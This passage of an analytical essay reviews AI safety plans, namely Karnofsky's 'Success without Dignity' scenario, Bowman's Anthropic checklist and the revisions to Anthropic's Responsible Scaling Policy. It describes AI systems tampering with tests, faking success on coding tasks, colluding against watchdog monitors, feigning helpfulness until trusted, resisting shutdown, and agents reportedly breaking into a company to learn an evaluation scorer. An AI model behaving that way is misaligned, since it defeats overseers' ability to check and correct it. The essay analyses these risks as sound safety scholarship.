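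This claim is modest, since it is compatible with an 89% chance of takeover. It also leaves out catastrophic misuse and war between great powers, which cooperative development is also supposed to prevent. Karnofsky thinks the burden of proof is on the other side, because takeover is a fairly specific event and his conditions allow many different futures. That is a reasonable answer to someone certain of disaster, but it does little to show whether the chance of success is 15% or 80%.

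Karnofsky has since become more hopeful that AI will go well, though less hopeful that people will handle it responsibly. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he rated humanity's handling of AI as close to 0 out of 10. According to the accompanying summary, he puts the odds of things going well at roughly 50/50 even if people remain reckless. He stressed that this is still far more risk than anyone should take.

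Before "Success without Dignity", Karnofsky had written two other success stories, one with a fairly gradual takeoff and one with a more abrupt one. Both need a leading AI company and an organisation for standards and monitoring to make a long series of good choices. In a related nearcast, an imaginary company called Magma can delay a system by 6 to 24 months to make it safer, without a competitor releasing a similar but less safe one first. Magma has both the lead time that cooperative development calls for and the will to use it. "Success without Dignity" considers the case where nobody has either.

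### The initial alignment problem

Karnofsky divides the danger into two problems. The initial alignment problem is to develop the first AI systems that are both very powerful and safe. He calls these systems "human-level-ish" because they would have different strengths and weaknesses from a person but wouldn't be far more capable overall.

He assumes that developers train them in two stages. In generative pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in a vast collection of mostly human writing. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the developers strengthen whatever behaviour earned approval. Karnofsky thinks this process is likely to produce dangerous AI by default, but that much depends on four things nobody can yet predict:

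- How accurate the reinforcement is. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever its program passes a set of tests. If the model can pass by tampering with the tests, training will teach it to tamper. The fewer such opportunities there are, the safer the result, and companies have commercial reasons to remove them.
- How naturally the model generalises in the intended way. From human writing it may learn the idea of doing what a supervisor is hoping for, and also the idea of fooling the supervisor. If basic audits make fooling people difficult, a little reinforcement could be enough to favour the honest behaviour.
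- Whether developers reward outcomes or supervise the process. A model that works unsupervised for a long time and is then judged on the result has plenty of room to learn deception. One whose every step needs human approval has much less. Rewarding outcomes is probably the more powerful method, so developers will be tempted to use it.
- Whether capable AI tends to form ambitious goals. Some theorists expect any sufficiently capable system to become a "maximiser", which pursues one aim as far as it can. Karnofsky considers this unresolved, and sees nothing in current methods that is clearly set up to produce maximisers.

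Karnofsky thinks aligning human-level AI could be easy, or even trivial, but could also be extremely hard. For the cases in between, he describes three countermeasures that need luck but no new breakthrough.

The simplest method is to have AI systems watch one another. Developers could train "watchdogs" to make the best case that another system is dangerous. People would investigate a random sample of the accusations in depth, and training would reward the important, correct ones and penalise the spurious ones. A watchdog with human-level ability might do this well, because it would be looking for flaws in systems much like itself. The method fails if the watchdog and the system it is watching can collude.

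Red-teaming means searching for situations in which a model misbehaves, then training the misbehaviour away. This is hard for situations that developers can't stage convincingly, such as a real opportunity to seize power. Some researchers hope to simulate a model's reaction to such situations without constructing them.

The last countermeasure is to train on a model's internal states, for instance by finding the pattern that goes with dishonesty and penalising it. This could just teach the model to disguise the pattern, but Karnofsky hopes that disguising its own thoughts is too difficult for a roughly human-level system.

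All three countermeasures will probably become less effective as AI improves. People will find it harder to judge an argument between two systems cleverer than they are, and a more capable model may notice when it is being tested. But the countermeasures only have to work long enough for people to get useful help from the systems they restrain.

In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky lowered the requirement further by distinguishing AI that is misaligned from AI that is both misaligned and power-seeking, a distinction he takes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He regards current models as clearly misaligned, since they often do things their developers don't want. But many people would like to rule the world, and nearly all of them hold jobs and obey the law because they have no realistic chance of ruling it. Human-level AI might be similar. 80,000 Hours quoted to him a document he had shared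 privately, in which he wrote that if three other AIs were watching him and someone was probing his brain with even moderate success, he would consider his own takeover plans pretty hopeless. He replied that this was only part of his view, because AI systems may not seek power at all.

### The deployment problem

Even after somebody has safe human-level AI, other people can still build something worse. Karnofsky calls this the deployment problem. More advanced systems will follow, perhaps designed by the human-level ones, and the countermeasures may not work on them. AI also becomes cheaper to build, until someone careless or malicious can do it.

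But the world now has far more labour to deal with these threats. Karnofsky suggests that a few months could yield thousands or millions of person-years of work. For example, a million AI copies working at human speed for three months would do 250,000 years of continuous work, and at ten times human speed they would do 2.5 million. They could study alignment, measure risks, search for security flaws, and monitor other projects.

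They could equally well be used to make AI more powerful, so the total matters less than how developers divide it between safety and capabilities. Karnofsky's partial answer is that safety research doesn't have to keep pace with capabilities research forever, because one sufficiently good result could change the situation. He describes three developments that might decide the outcome.

In one scenario, researchers find an alignment method that is cheap, easy to use, and keeps working as systems become more capable. Most developers then adopt it because they also want systems that follow instructions.

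Alternatively, someone demonstrates the danger so convincingly that policy changes. AI systems help produce the evidence and persuade key officials, who then work aggressively towards a regime of standards and monitoring. Karnofsky adds that this regime could be very aggressive if a government or coalition uses a lead in AI to stop others from developing the technology.

The remaining possibility is that something else decisively improves the situation. Karnofsky's example is cybersecurity. If AI becomes good enough at finding and fixing security flaws, defenders could gain an advantage over attackers, and people might be able to contain even extremely capable AI.

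Any of these could make misaligned systems rare compared with aligned ones. Karnofsky expects this advantage to reinforce itself, because people and their aligned AIs can use their greater numbers to win support for measures that keep misaligned systems rare. Aligned systems would also crowd misaligned ones out of the economy, which is a goal of cooperative development. In 2025 he argued that if one side has 70, 90 or 99% of the resources, it will probably win. He pointed out that societies mostly maintain the rule of law even though the police are more constrained than criminals.

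Even if alignment takes little extra effort, a large majority of AI systems may not end up aligned. Karnofsky himself wrote in 2022 that the situation would be nerve-wracking even if making AI safe took only about 10% more effort, because so many developers might not bother. For a large majority to be aligned without further intervention, safety must take very little extra effort, or customers must insist on it.

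Aligned systems are also hard to count. In the interview, Karnofsky said he considers it close to the best strategy for an AI that wants power to make no move for it, and to be helpful, harmless and honest until people have put it in charge of nearly everything. An apparently overwhelming majority of aligned systems might therefore consist partly, or mostly, of systems that are waiting. Copies of one model are especially worrying because they share the same flaws, so even a million copies provide only one independent chance of having got alignment right. Karnofsky agreed that if almost all AIs were trying to take over, people would be in serious trouble even if the AIs had different reasons.

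### The three objections he answers

Karnofsky considers three objections to the scenario. He finds each of them plausible, but less than 50% likely to be correct.

One risk is that AI might become much more powerful than its supervisors very quickly, so that people have to align superhuman systems without first having human-level ones to help. Karnofsky expects an explosive takeoff by historical standards, possibly with only months between human-level AI and something far beyond it, but he thinks months could be enough time. If automated AI research mainly increases the number of systems, the problem stays manageable for longer than if it mainly makes each system smarter. He admits that the second outcome seems more likely.

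It may also be nearly impossible for an AI to reach human-level ability without ambitious, misaligned aims. Karnofsky rejects this as a default assumption, which is his main disagreement with MIRI.

The third concerns the offence-defence balance. The researcher Steven Byrnes has argued that a few misaligned systems might cause a catastrophe even if aligned ones greatly outnumber them. Karnofsky replies that there is little historical evidence of such an extreme asymmetry. A few people do want to cause mass destruction whatever the consequences for themselves, but so far none has been able to destroy civilisation. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised biological weapons as an exception, and added that armies might hand real power to AI sooner than they would like because they fear their rivals are doing so. Karnofsky accepted that recklessness would sometimes be an advantage, but still thought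 the side with more resources should expect to win.

Even if each of the three objections is unlikely to be correct, at least one of them may well be. Karnofsky doesn't combine his estimates, but suppose each objection has a 49% chance of being correct, the highest whole percentage his answer allows, and that the three are independent. The chance that none is correct is then 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51, or about 13%.

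The objections probably aren't independent. A fast takeoff, for example, would leave less time to discover hidden aims or build defences, which makes the other two objections more likely to apply. In the table, each objection stays at 49% overall, and only the relationship between them changes.

| How the three objections are related | Chance that none is correct |
|---|---|
| Independent | 13% |
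| If takeoff is too fast, each of the other two rises to 70%; if not, each falls to 29% | 26% |
| All correct together or all wrong together | 51% |
| At least one is always correct | 0% |

The more the objections depend on a common cause, the more likely the scenario is to succeed, because the problems then tend to occur together, leaving more worlds with none of them. The last row shows the opposite case, where avoiding one problem means running into another. That assumption is possible in principle but hard to justify here.

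These figures are not probabilities of survival, because humanity could survive even if one of the objections is correct, and something else could go wrong if they all fail. If the objections are independent, each could be 53% likely and the chance of avoiding all three would still be just above 10%. For that chance to reach 50%, each could be no more than about 21% likely. Someone could therefore accept Karnofsky's 2023 claim and reasonably reject his 2025 optimism.

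### Soares, Yudkowsky and the commenters

Nate Soares of MIRI debated the second objection with Karnofsky at length. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that, as he recalled, Soares argued that an AI trained only to predict text would either never reach human-level intelligence or have to acquire power-seeking motives on the way. Karnofsky warned that he might not be doing the argument justice. On this view, difficult thinking already involves power-seeking in some sense, so developers could not avoid the danger by training more gently.

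Karnofsky's counterexample is that many capable people, himself included, have a mix of desires and scruples that don't add up to one goal. He sees no sign that the smartest people are more single-minded than others. This shows that human-level intelligence can exist without relentless pursuit of a single aim. It is weaker evidence about AI, whose drives come from a different process, and weaker still about AI far beyond human level, as Karnofsky concedes.

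Karnofsky was less sure of himself in 2023 than this may suggest. He wrote that he could imagine becoming about 70% confident of Soares's view if he did a lot of thinking he hadn't done. If that objection had a 70% chance of being correct, and the others were still independent with a 49% chance each, the chance that none is correct would drop to about 8%, which is below his threshold.

Karnofsky thinks many modest things help, including better security, better standards, and people who communicate well with regulators. Such small improvements would achieve almost nothing if humanity were at the flat bottom of Yudkowsky's logistic curve, where the only sensible plan would be to gain time and look for brilliant new ideas. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed*, which extends Karnofsky's earlier nearcast, roughly estimates that a twofold change in efforts to reduce risk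 would change the risk by between 0.1 and 10% in relative terms. The two contributors' central estimates are 3% and 0.4%. If the risk were 50%, those would be changes of 1.5 and 0.2 percentage points, which suggests that the curve has some slope, but not much.

Several readers disputed the starting assumption that luck could be enough. One argued that inventors of revolutionary technologies have almost never shown much foresight about long-term effects. For example, social media companies made few efforts to prevent social harm, and the food industry did little about obesity. This reader thought people were never really in control of technological progress, so a good future requires radical improvement, not just the absence of a catastrophe. They also thought a slow takeoff might make matters worse by increasing the number of actors who have to coordinate.

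Karnofsky says most successful human efforts look like a "dumpster fire" from close up, including the eradication of smallpox and the avoidance of nuclear war since 1945. In 2025 he added the response to Covid-19, in which much of the policy was poor but the vaccines arrived quickly. Flawed measures may still work, just as a bed net with large holes may still prevent malaria.

Both arguments have some merit, partly because they concern different outcomes. Poor foresight about social media is a good reason to expect AI to do serious harm, but a weaker reason to expect people to lose control of it altogether. Karnofsky's examples are all cases in which people survived, and they are weaker evidence than they seem because nobody would be alive to list a case in which muddling through had led to extinction. The critical reader also thought that such general comparisons can't settle much, and that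 arguments about alignment difficulty and takeoff speed matter far more.

### How the premises of 2023 have aged

Karnofsky's optimism about the initial alignment problem depended partly on how developers trained models in 2023, which he described as "lots of generative pretraining, tiny amounts of reinforcement learning". A model trained this way would absorb many human concepts and have few opportunities to learn that deceiving its supervisors brings reward. He could imagine such models becoming transformative with greater scale, the ability to handle images or video, longer working memory, and a way to delegate tasks to copies of themselves. But he guessed that developers would come to rely more on rewarding models for outcomes.

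By mid-2025, reinforcement learning had a much larger part in training, and the description from 2023 no longer applied. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he had expected this, and had expected worse. In his earlier writing, he described developers telling an AI to make money, leaving it alone for a long time, and rewarding it according to the result. Instead, companies were mostly training models on fairly short tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as programming problems. Such training might produce AI that can automate AI research without ever rewarding a model for accumulating power.

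He illustrated the difference with evolution, which he called close to the "maximal power-seeking training process". Under natural selection, a person in effect has 80 years to leave descendants by any means, and can spend the first 30 gathering power and the rest using it. An AI trained on programming tasks is more like someone who has spent a whole career as a software engineer. That person may have learned to cut corners and play office politics, but probably hasn't learned to plan world conquest.

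This keeps the conclusion but replaces one of its premises. In 2023 Karnofsky was reassured that there was little reinforcement learning, and in 2025 that the tasks were short. The new premise could also fail, since he expected tasks to lengthen, perhaps to days, and was not confident that they would stay narrow. His strongest reason for expecting power-seeking AI is still that companies will eventually want systems that can handle open-ended, ambitious tasks, and will train them in a hurry.

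The other evidence from 2025 is mixed. Models often faked success on programming tasks, which means the reinforcement had not been accurate. When xAI tried to make its chatbot Grok less "woke", Grok began producing antisemitic statements and calling itself "MechaHitler", which suggests that models don't always generalise as intended. But Karnofsky saw little sign of models trying to acquire money or set up copies of themselves beyond human control, although many people were looking for this. He thought it was unclear what to conclude from the experiments in which models resisted shutdown.

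That assessment needs revising after July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. The testing organisation METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. Chasing a score is different from wanting power, but if agents will attack an outside company and coordinate with one another for a score, that difference offers less protection than Karnofsky's software engineer example suggests. Coordination among AIs would also defeat a system of AI watchdogs.

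Another premise, that AI would not rush through the human range of ability, has held up better. In older accounts of superintelligence, AI goes from the level of a chimpanzee to far beyond Einstein almost without pausing. Karnofsky considers this picture refuted. He thinks AI passed the lower end of human ability around GPT-4 in 2023, and by the time of the interview researchers had had more than two years to study systems clever enough to be informative but not clever enough to take over. The scenario needs a similar interval between AI that can do most safety research and AI that nobody can control, but the earlier interval doesn't guarantee one.

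He thought the political situation had worsened. In 2023, leading scientists and company heads warned publicly of extinction, and Britain held an international summit. By 2025, moderate regulatory proposals had met intense hostility, and there had been a US attempt to suspend state AI laws without a federal law to replace them. His private document on these changes was titled "Less Dignity, More Hope". But there was also far more practical safety research to do than when he wrote the scenario, so in that respect the world had already done better than minimal dignity.

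### How much cooperation does it need?

The scenario resembles cooperative development in that many developers remain active, no single AI controls the rest, and aligned systems spread through the economy and do defensive work. But rivals make no agreement, no rules help careful companies stay ahead, and nobody deliberately uses a lead to prepare defences. If the outcome is good, it is because alignment was easy and safe systems turned out to be numerous. The scenario belongs in the lower half of Martin's scale of alignment difficulty.

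Two of the three decisive developments also need little cooperation. Developers could adopt a cheap alignment method for selfish reasons, and banks or hospitals would install better security to protect themselves. The third, a convincing demonstration of danger, could lead to common international rules, which would be cooperative development in the full sense. It could also lead a government or coalition to force everyone else to stop, which would count as strategic advantage in the typology.

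Karnofsky's 2025 version leaves slightly more room for agreement. He hoped that AI workers might produce, among other things, technology in those few months for enforcing promises between parties who don't trust each other, so that one developer could credibly agree to build only safe AI if another did the same. Cooperation would then come from the first safe systems, whereas Martin and his co-authors want much of it in place beforehand.

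Karnofsky doesn't recommend waiting for that. He told 80,000 Hours that he sees no way to make the risk low unless government policy plays an important part and everyone has to follow the same rules. It's unclear whether leading developers would accept such rules, since he believes many of them don't want to slow down at all.

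## What does the Anthropic checklist ask for, and how much of it has been done?

In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic, set out the goals he thought the company would have to reach for superhuman AI to turn out well. Martin and his co-authors use it to illustrate cooperative development. It is closer to a plan than their other illustration, in which Karnofsky asked how humanity might survive without much of one.

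Bowman wrote that nothing in the checklist was a firm commitment by Anthropic, and that most people there would disagree with at least a few of its major points. He published it with permission, as a snapshot of discussions inside the company, and meant it for Anthropic or any developer in a similar position. He also warned that it was biased towards technical research and catastrophic risks because of his job.

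Bowman defines TAI much as Martin and his co-authors do, and assumes it is possible and will probably arrive this decade, in a world much like today's. He assumes it could speed up AI research so much that substantially superhuman systems follow within a few months or years. He expects these systems to work on their own for long stretches, and to be extremely destructive if developers deploy them carelessly. He also assumes alignment takes real effort and gets harder as systems become more powerful. He considers each assumption plausible enough to plan for, but not certain.

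### Three chapters

Bowman divides the work into three chapters by how capable Anthropic's best models are, and matches the chapters to the AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Models that could do more harm without protection were assigned higher levels and needed stricter safeguards. Anthropic had described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in some detail. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

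In Chapter 1, "Preparation", the best models are not yet TAI and need ASL-2 or ASL-3 safeguards, or perhaps the beginnings of ASL-4. Most of the work falls in this chapter, for which Bowman lists nineteen goals. He describes ASL-4 as covering near-human autonomy and misuse that could plausibly be catastrophic. At that level the company must be able to stop all but the most sophisticated state attackers from stealing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief can run the model without its safeguards.

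In Chapter 2, "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", the best models start to qualify as TAI, but people can still roughly follow what they are doing. AI speeds up research on both capabilities and safety, and automated researchers of about human ability do much of the remaining alignment work. By the end of the chapter, Bowman wants developers to have "fully, perfectly" solved the core problems of alignment or reached an almost equally difficult goal that also rules out a catastrophic loss of control. His example of such a goal is corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people correct it or shut it down. He expects the chapter to begin gradually but thinks it could end abruptly if AI research becomes self-reinforcing.

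In Chapter 3, "Life after TAI", the best models are broadly superhuman and need ASL-5 safeguards. Bowman lists no goals for this chapter because he hopes there will be none left. If the main safety problems are still unsolved by then, events will probably move too fast for anyone to recover from a serious mistake.

### What the company would do itself

Bowman calls staying close to the frontier perhaps the top priority of Chapter 1, subject to safety constraints that could be very demanding. Much of Anthropic's safety research depends on access to the most advanced models, he argues, so the company would lose most of its chance to contribute if it ran short of computing power, failed at a large training run or missed a major change in methods. He also wants Anthropic to protect its research secrets so that it can stay in or near the lead. He thinks this may be much harder than protecting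 model weights, because an important finding can fit into a few sentences that departing employees will remember.

This goal is the hardest to reconcile with cooperation. Under cooperative development, common rules help careful companies stay ahead, but under this goal a careful company keeps up by its own efforts. If several developers follow the same advice, each has to move faster because the others do, and each can sincerely say it is doing so for safety. Bowman answers that a company near the frontier can set an example by being demonstrably safe and still competitive, which would show that safety is commercially practical.

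The RSP was supposed to provide that demonstration. Bowman wanted its commitments to be strict enough to prevent unacceptable risks, but not so strict that the company would have to pause for no good reason and lose its credibility. They also had to be precise enough for outsiders to trust, without committing the company years in advance to work that might prove useless.

Bowman proposed a test of whether such a policy is well written. He called it the LeCun Test, evidently after Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who is sceptical of these dangers. Suppose another frontier developer adopts a copy of the policy as binding, and puts someone in charge of it who thinks most worries about advanced AI are nonsense. The policy passes if the developer would still behave safely, or would at least fail in a way that everyone could see. Bowman compares this to a common cybersecurity standard, which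 gives some protection even to a company that doesn't expect to be attacked. The test matters for cooperative development because common rules have to work on companies whose leaders don't believe in the danger.

Bowman also wanted Anthropic to be ready to halt the development and deployment of new frontier models if making TAI safe turned out to be extremely difficult. The halt would have to last until the company had adequate safeguards, with no guarantee of when that would be. This could mean cancelling major products and, at worst, could threaten the company's survival. He thought preparation could determine whether the company recovered from the damage to its finances and morale.

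### What it needs from everyone else

Bowman expected Anthropic to justify its decisions from ASL-4 onwards with safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. He describes three lines of defence against a bad safety case. The safety teams do the work, and separate teams for compliance and stress-testing try to find what they missed. The board then makes the final decision, with support from outside partners and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which he describes as controlling.

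Bowman thought the board would decide reasonably but would struggle to convince outsiders that it had. The obvious remedy is for Anthropic to commit to deferring to independent organisations, possibly including government bodies. Without such organisations, he found it hard to see how the RSP could pass the LeCun Test. He wanted several of them, trusted so widely that a developer who avoided them all would look suspicious. He called their absence the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic couldn't directly address, since a judge that Anthropic created would have a conflict of interest. One commenter on the checklist thought Anthropic could do considerably more about this than Bowman suggested, and doubted that its board was independent enough to act as a check in the meantime.

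Other goals concern society's defences. Bowman thought it very unlikely that the whole AI industry would keep tools for cyberattacks and persuasion under control indefinitely, so he wanted Anthropic to help governments harden critical infrastructure. He was careful about the company's role because it lacks the expertise and legitimacy to settle such matters alone. He also wanted researchers to turn early evidence of a danger in real models into a simple, rigorous demonstration that officials can understand. Towards the end of Chapter 2, he wanted to deploy AI that helps people forecast, reach agreement and make important decisions, which resembles the AI advisers that Shulman proposed for governments.

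The last cooperative element is the handover of major decisions. Bowman expects that by Chapter 3 governments will be heavily involved and Anthropic will have made most of its important decisions. If it still has major decisions to make, he thinks its main aim should be to pass them to institutions or processes with the democratic legitimacy and wisdom to make them well. He adds that some of these institutions may not exist yet.

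The remaining goals are mostly technical. Researchers have to align early TAI well enough to use it for research, mainly through scalable oversight, which means supervising work too long or difficult for people to check in full. They also need monitoring and other external safeguards that would prevent serious harm even if the model were trying to cause it. Other goals cover mechanistic interpretability (working out what is happening inside a model), tests that a model can't cheat on, forecasts of dangerous capabilities, and research infrastructure that can change quickly. Bowman includes AI welfare in both Chapter 1 and Chapter 2. In Chapter 2, security has to withstand top-priority attacks by the most advanced states, which probably means isolating some computers from any network.

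### The pledge to pause

In its first RSP, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Bowman's preparations for a pause were meant to support that commitment. Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, less than eighteen months after Bowman published his list.

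Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two columns. The first lists what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. The second is more ambitious and lists what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the second column unilaterally, because the risk to society depends on every developer. If one developer stops while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research.

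The new policy still requires a delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

- Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon. It will then hold back until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
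- Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument for their own systems. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good, as far as it can tell.

The first of these commits the company to using a lead for safety, as Karnofsky's imaginary company Magma did and as cooperative development asks of careful developers. But neither commitment applies in a close race with even one careless rival. The old pledge covered that case, in which the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

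### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still unclear. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. Second, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged the strictest standard of weight security "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

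Anthropic could have quietly solved its problem by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to meet them, but it said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change since February 2025 and led the rewriting, explained his reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies with METR in 2023. He wrote that a large voluntary pause was never one of his main goals for them, and that METR's first description included an escape clause for a company that had tried every other remedy while rivals pressed ahead dangerously. Such a company could continue too, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that what it was doing was no longer safe.

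Karnofsky's most revealing argument is that the old policy made it harder to judge models honestly. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the next major thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to have the required security in time without something close to a pause. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore do the company enormous damage. He felt great pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result, but his account confirms the weak point of his own if-then commitments, which is that they depend on a company's honesty about its own tests.

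He also doubts that a unilateral pause would achieve much. He expects that some companies close behind the frontier would see it as an opportunity, and that in the present political climate Anthropic would look deluded and alarmist. He thinks a company that is winning can propose a truce more credibly than one that has dropped out. Although he is listed as a supporter of cooperative development, he doesn't think the race to powerful AI is a coordination problem, because he believes some of the companies wouldn't stop even if the others did. He doesn't rule out a unilateral pause in future, but he doubts that anyone can specify the right circumstances for one in advance.

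### The critics' answer

The critics mostly objected to how easily Anthropic had abandoned its commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that these included a commitment not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. In his next post, he wrote that many people had relied on these promises when making important decisions.

A reader who replied to Karnofsky said Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company, and that outsiders should hold it to the thresholds. The reader had argued for years that no company could make itself secure against state-backed hackers on that timescale, and that Anthropic would have to change the requirement or destroy itself. The reader said employees had dismissed this as ignorance of cybersecurity. The reader and Karnofsky agree on the practical question. The reader's complaint is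 that Anthropic made a promise it should have known it couldn't keep, which is also a reason to doubt its judgement about harder problems such as alignment.

Anticipating this criticism, Karnofsky says that Anthropic could always revise the RSP, and describes the commitments to pause as "implied". He accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But the policy's own wording supports the critics. Anthropic had the right to change the policy, but according to the company, the earlier version did commit it to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

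It is harder to decide whether the change was wise. If Karnofsky is right that the old rule was distorting Anthropic's tests, keeping it could have produced false reassurance instead of a pause. But the old rule might also have made Anthropic argue harder for regulation, since only rules that also bound its rivals could have spared it from pausing alone. Anthropic had done more than any other company to promote voluntary promises to stop, and it dropped its own when it faced the prospect of having to keep it. For cooperative development, it seems fairly clear that other companies' promises deserve at least as much doubt.

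### Goals and record

The rewrite affected several of Bowman's other goals. Karnofsky wrote that an "adversarially designed" policy, one that would improve a company even if nobody there cared about safety, has never been a good goal for RSPs. This is close to a direct rejection of the LeCun Test. He thinks people don't yet understand the risks well enough to write such detailed rules without making them harmful, and that such policies work mainly because some employees believe in them. He would rather companies compete on the quality of what they publish.

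Anthropic therefore now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, with an estimate of the remaining danger. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which it describes as a "forcing function" for work that needs many departments to cooperate. Karnofsky compares the Roadmap to running a race, where trying for a personal record produces a faster time than trying for the world record. In a log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had met two of the goals by launching ambitious research projects on security and writing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Launching a project is an easy goal to meet, and the company has since replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

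Progress towards outside judges has been slow. The February policy requires an external review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers of the public version couldn't assess its conclusions. Reviewers see a nearly complete version and publish their opinion, but Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. If they rely largely on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Trust must also approve. Karnofsky admits that the threshold for compulsory review should ideally be lower, but says that the company has little experience of such reviews and that impartial reviewers are hard to find, because so many employees have friends in the field and may donate to the reviewing organisations. In April the company made the process somewhat more independent by giving the Trust the power to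 request a review and approve the choice of reviewers.

| What Bowman asked for | What had happened by mid-2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Stay near the frontier | Anthropic had the money to do so, after raising $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion | Anthropic |
| Put ASL-3 safeguards in place | Done in May 2025, though in the same month the company exempted theft by sophisticated insiders from the security standard | Anthropic; Anthropic |
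| Write a policy that passes the LeCun Test | Karnofsky rejected the aim | *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* |
| Let trusted third parties judge safety cases | Pilot reviews, with reviewers who can criticise but not decide | Anthropic; Anthropic |
| Strengthen society's defences | Begun, for example through Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use a cyber-capable model for defence and was expanding to about 150 more | Anthropic |
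| Be ready to pause | The general pledge was gone; delays remained for two situations, and the company said it was free to pause in others | Anthropic; Anthropic |
| Secure weights against the most capable states | No longer something Anthropic requires of itself before going ahead; research projects had started | Anthropic; Anthropic |
| Have AI do much of the safety research | In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its first threshold for automated AI research, but found this increasingly hard to rule out | Anthropic |
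| Hand major decisions to legitimate institutions | Anthropic recommended that third parties govern all relevant frontier developers, and noted that not even its own reports had an established reviewer | Anthropic |

The company has done best on goals it could reach alone and without too much sacrifice. The clearest example is its classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't have made them so robust without the RSP, because the work required many departments with other priorities to cooperate. He is unsure that it was worth the effort. The reader who replied to him estimated that someone could get around any current model's safeguards in roughly ten hours, which would hardly delay a serious attempt to build a weapon, but said they had spent only about five hours on the question.

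Most of these sources are Anthropic's own statements, so the table is better evidence of what the company has promised than of how well its safeguards work. The promises also keep changing. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, the fourth revision in less than five months.

### The missing middle

When the list appeared, Mowshowitz compared it to the business plan of the underpants gnomes in *South Park*, who collect underpants and expect to profit without knowing the step in between. Bowman's three stages are preparing for TAI, having the AI do the homework, and life after TAI. Mowshowitz agreed that the world would be in a far better position if developers did everything on the list, but he found no account of how to solve alignment or why these steps would be sufficient.

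That is a fair criticism of Chapter 2, where Bowman asks for a perfect solution and names no method for finding one. He would reply that researchers in Chapter 2 will have better models to study and a great deal of help from automated researchers. This shifts the problem without solving it, because people need to trust the automated researchers before they can rely on their work.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 post on the company's alignment blog, deals with that earlier problem. The name comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers would train a model as well as they can, then audit it with many different methods, such as looking for suspicious patterns in its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit found signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, rewind the training to before the problem arose,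 and try again. Once the warning signs disappeared, they would release the model and keep monitoring it. The post proposes about half a dozen largely independent checks, on the theory that a model of roughly human ability couldn't evade all of them.

The post acknowledges that if developers keep retraining until a model passes, they may only have found a misaligned model that the checks miss. This risk depends on how often training produces misaligned models. Suppose the checks miss one misaligned model in 100 and pass every aligned one. If half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, only about 1% of the models that pass are misaligned. If 99% of attempts do, about half of the models that pass the same checks are misaligned. Developers should therefore be suspicious of a model that passes after a long run of failures.

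The method is also meant only for early systems. The post predicts that it will become unreliable once models are far better than people at reasoning, which is when Bowman says a perfect solution is needed. Even before that, each retraining may be slow and expensive, and the post says success would then depend on competitors and regulators giving developers enough time. So the most detailed answer to Mowshowitz's objection relies on the lead time that cooperative development is supposed to provide.

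Timing is a problem for security too. Bowman expects TAI weights to be among the most sought-after objects in history, but he would let developers run early TAI with security that the most capable states could defeat. One commenter argued that protection against those states must be ready as soon as AI greatly speeds up AI research, and considered this the most important thing to get right if timelines are short. Otherwise, a state could steal the model just when a lead was most valuable, leaving the careful developer with almost no lead time.

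### Who decides afterwards?

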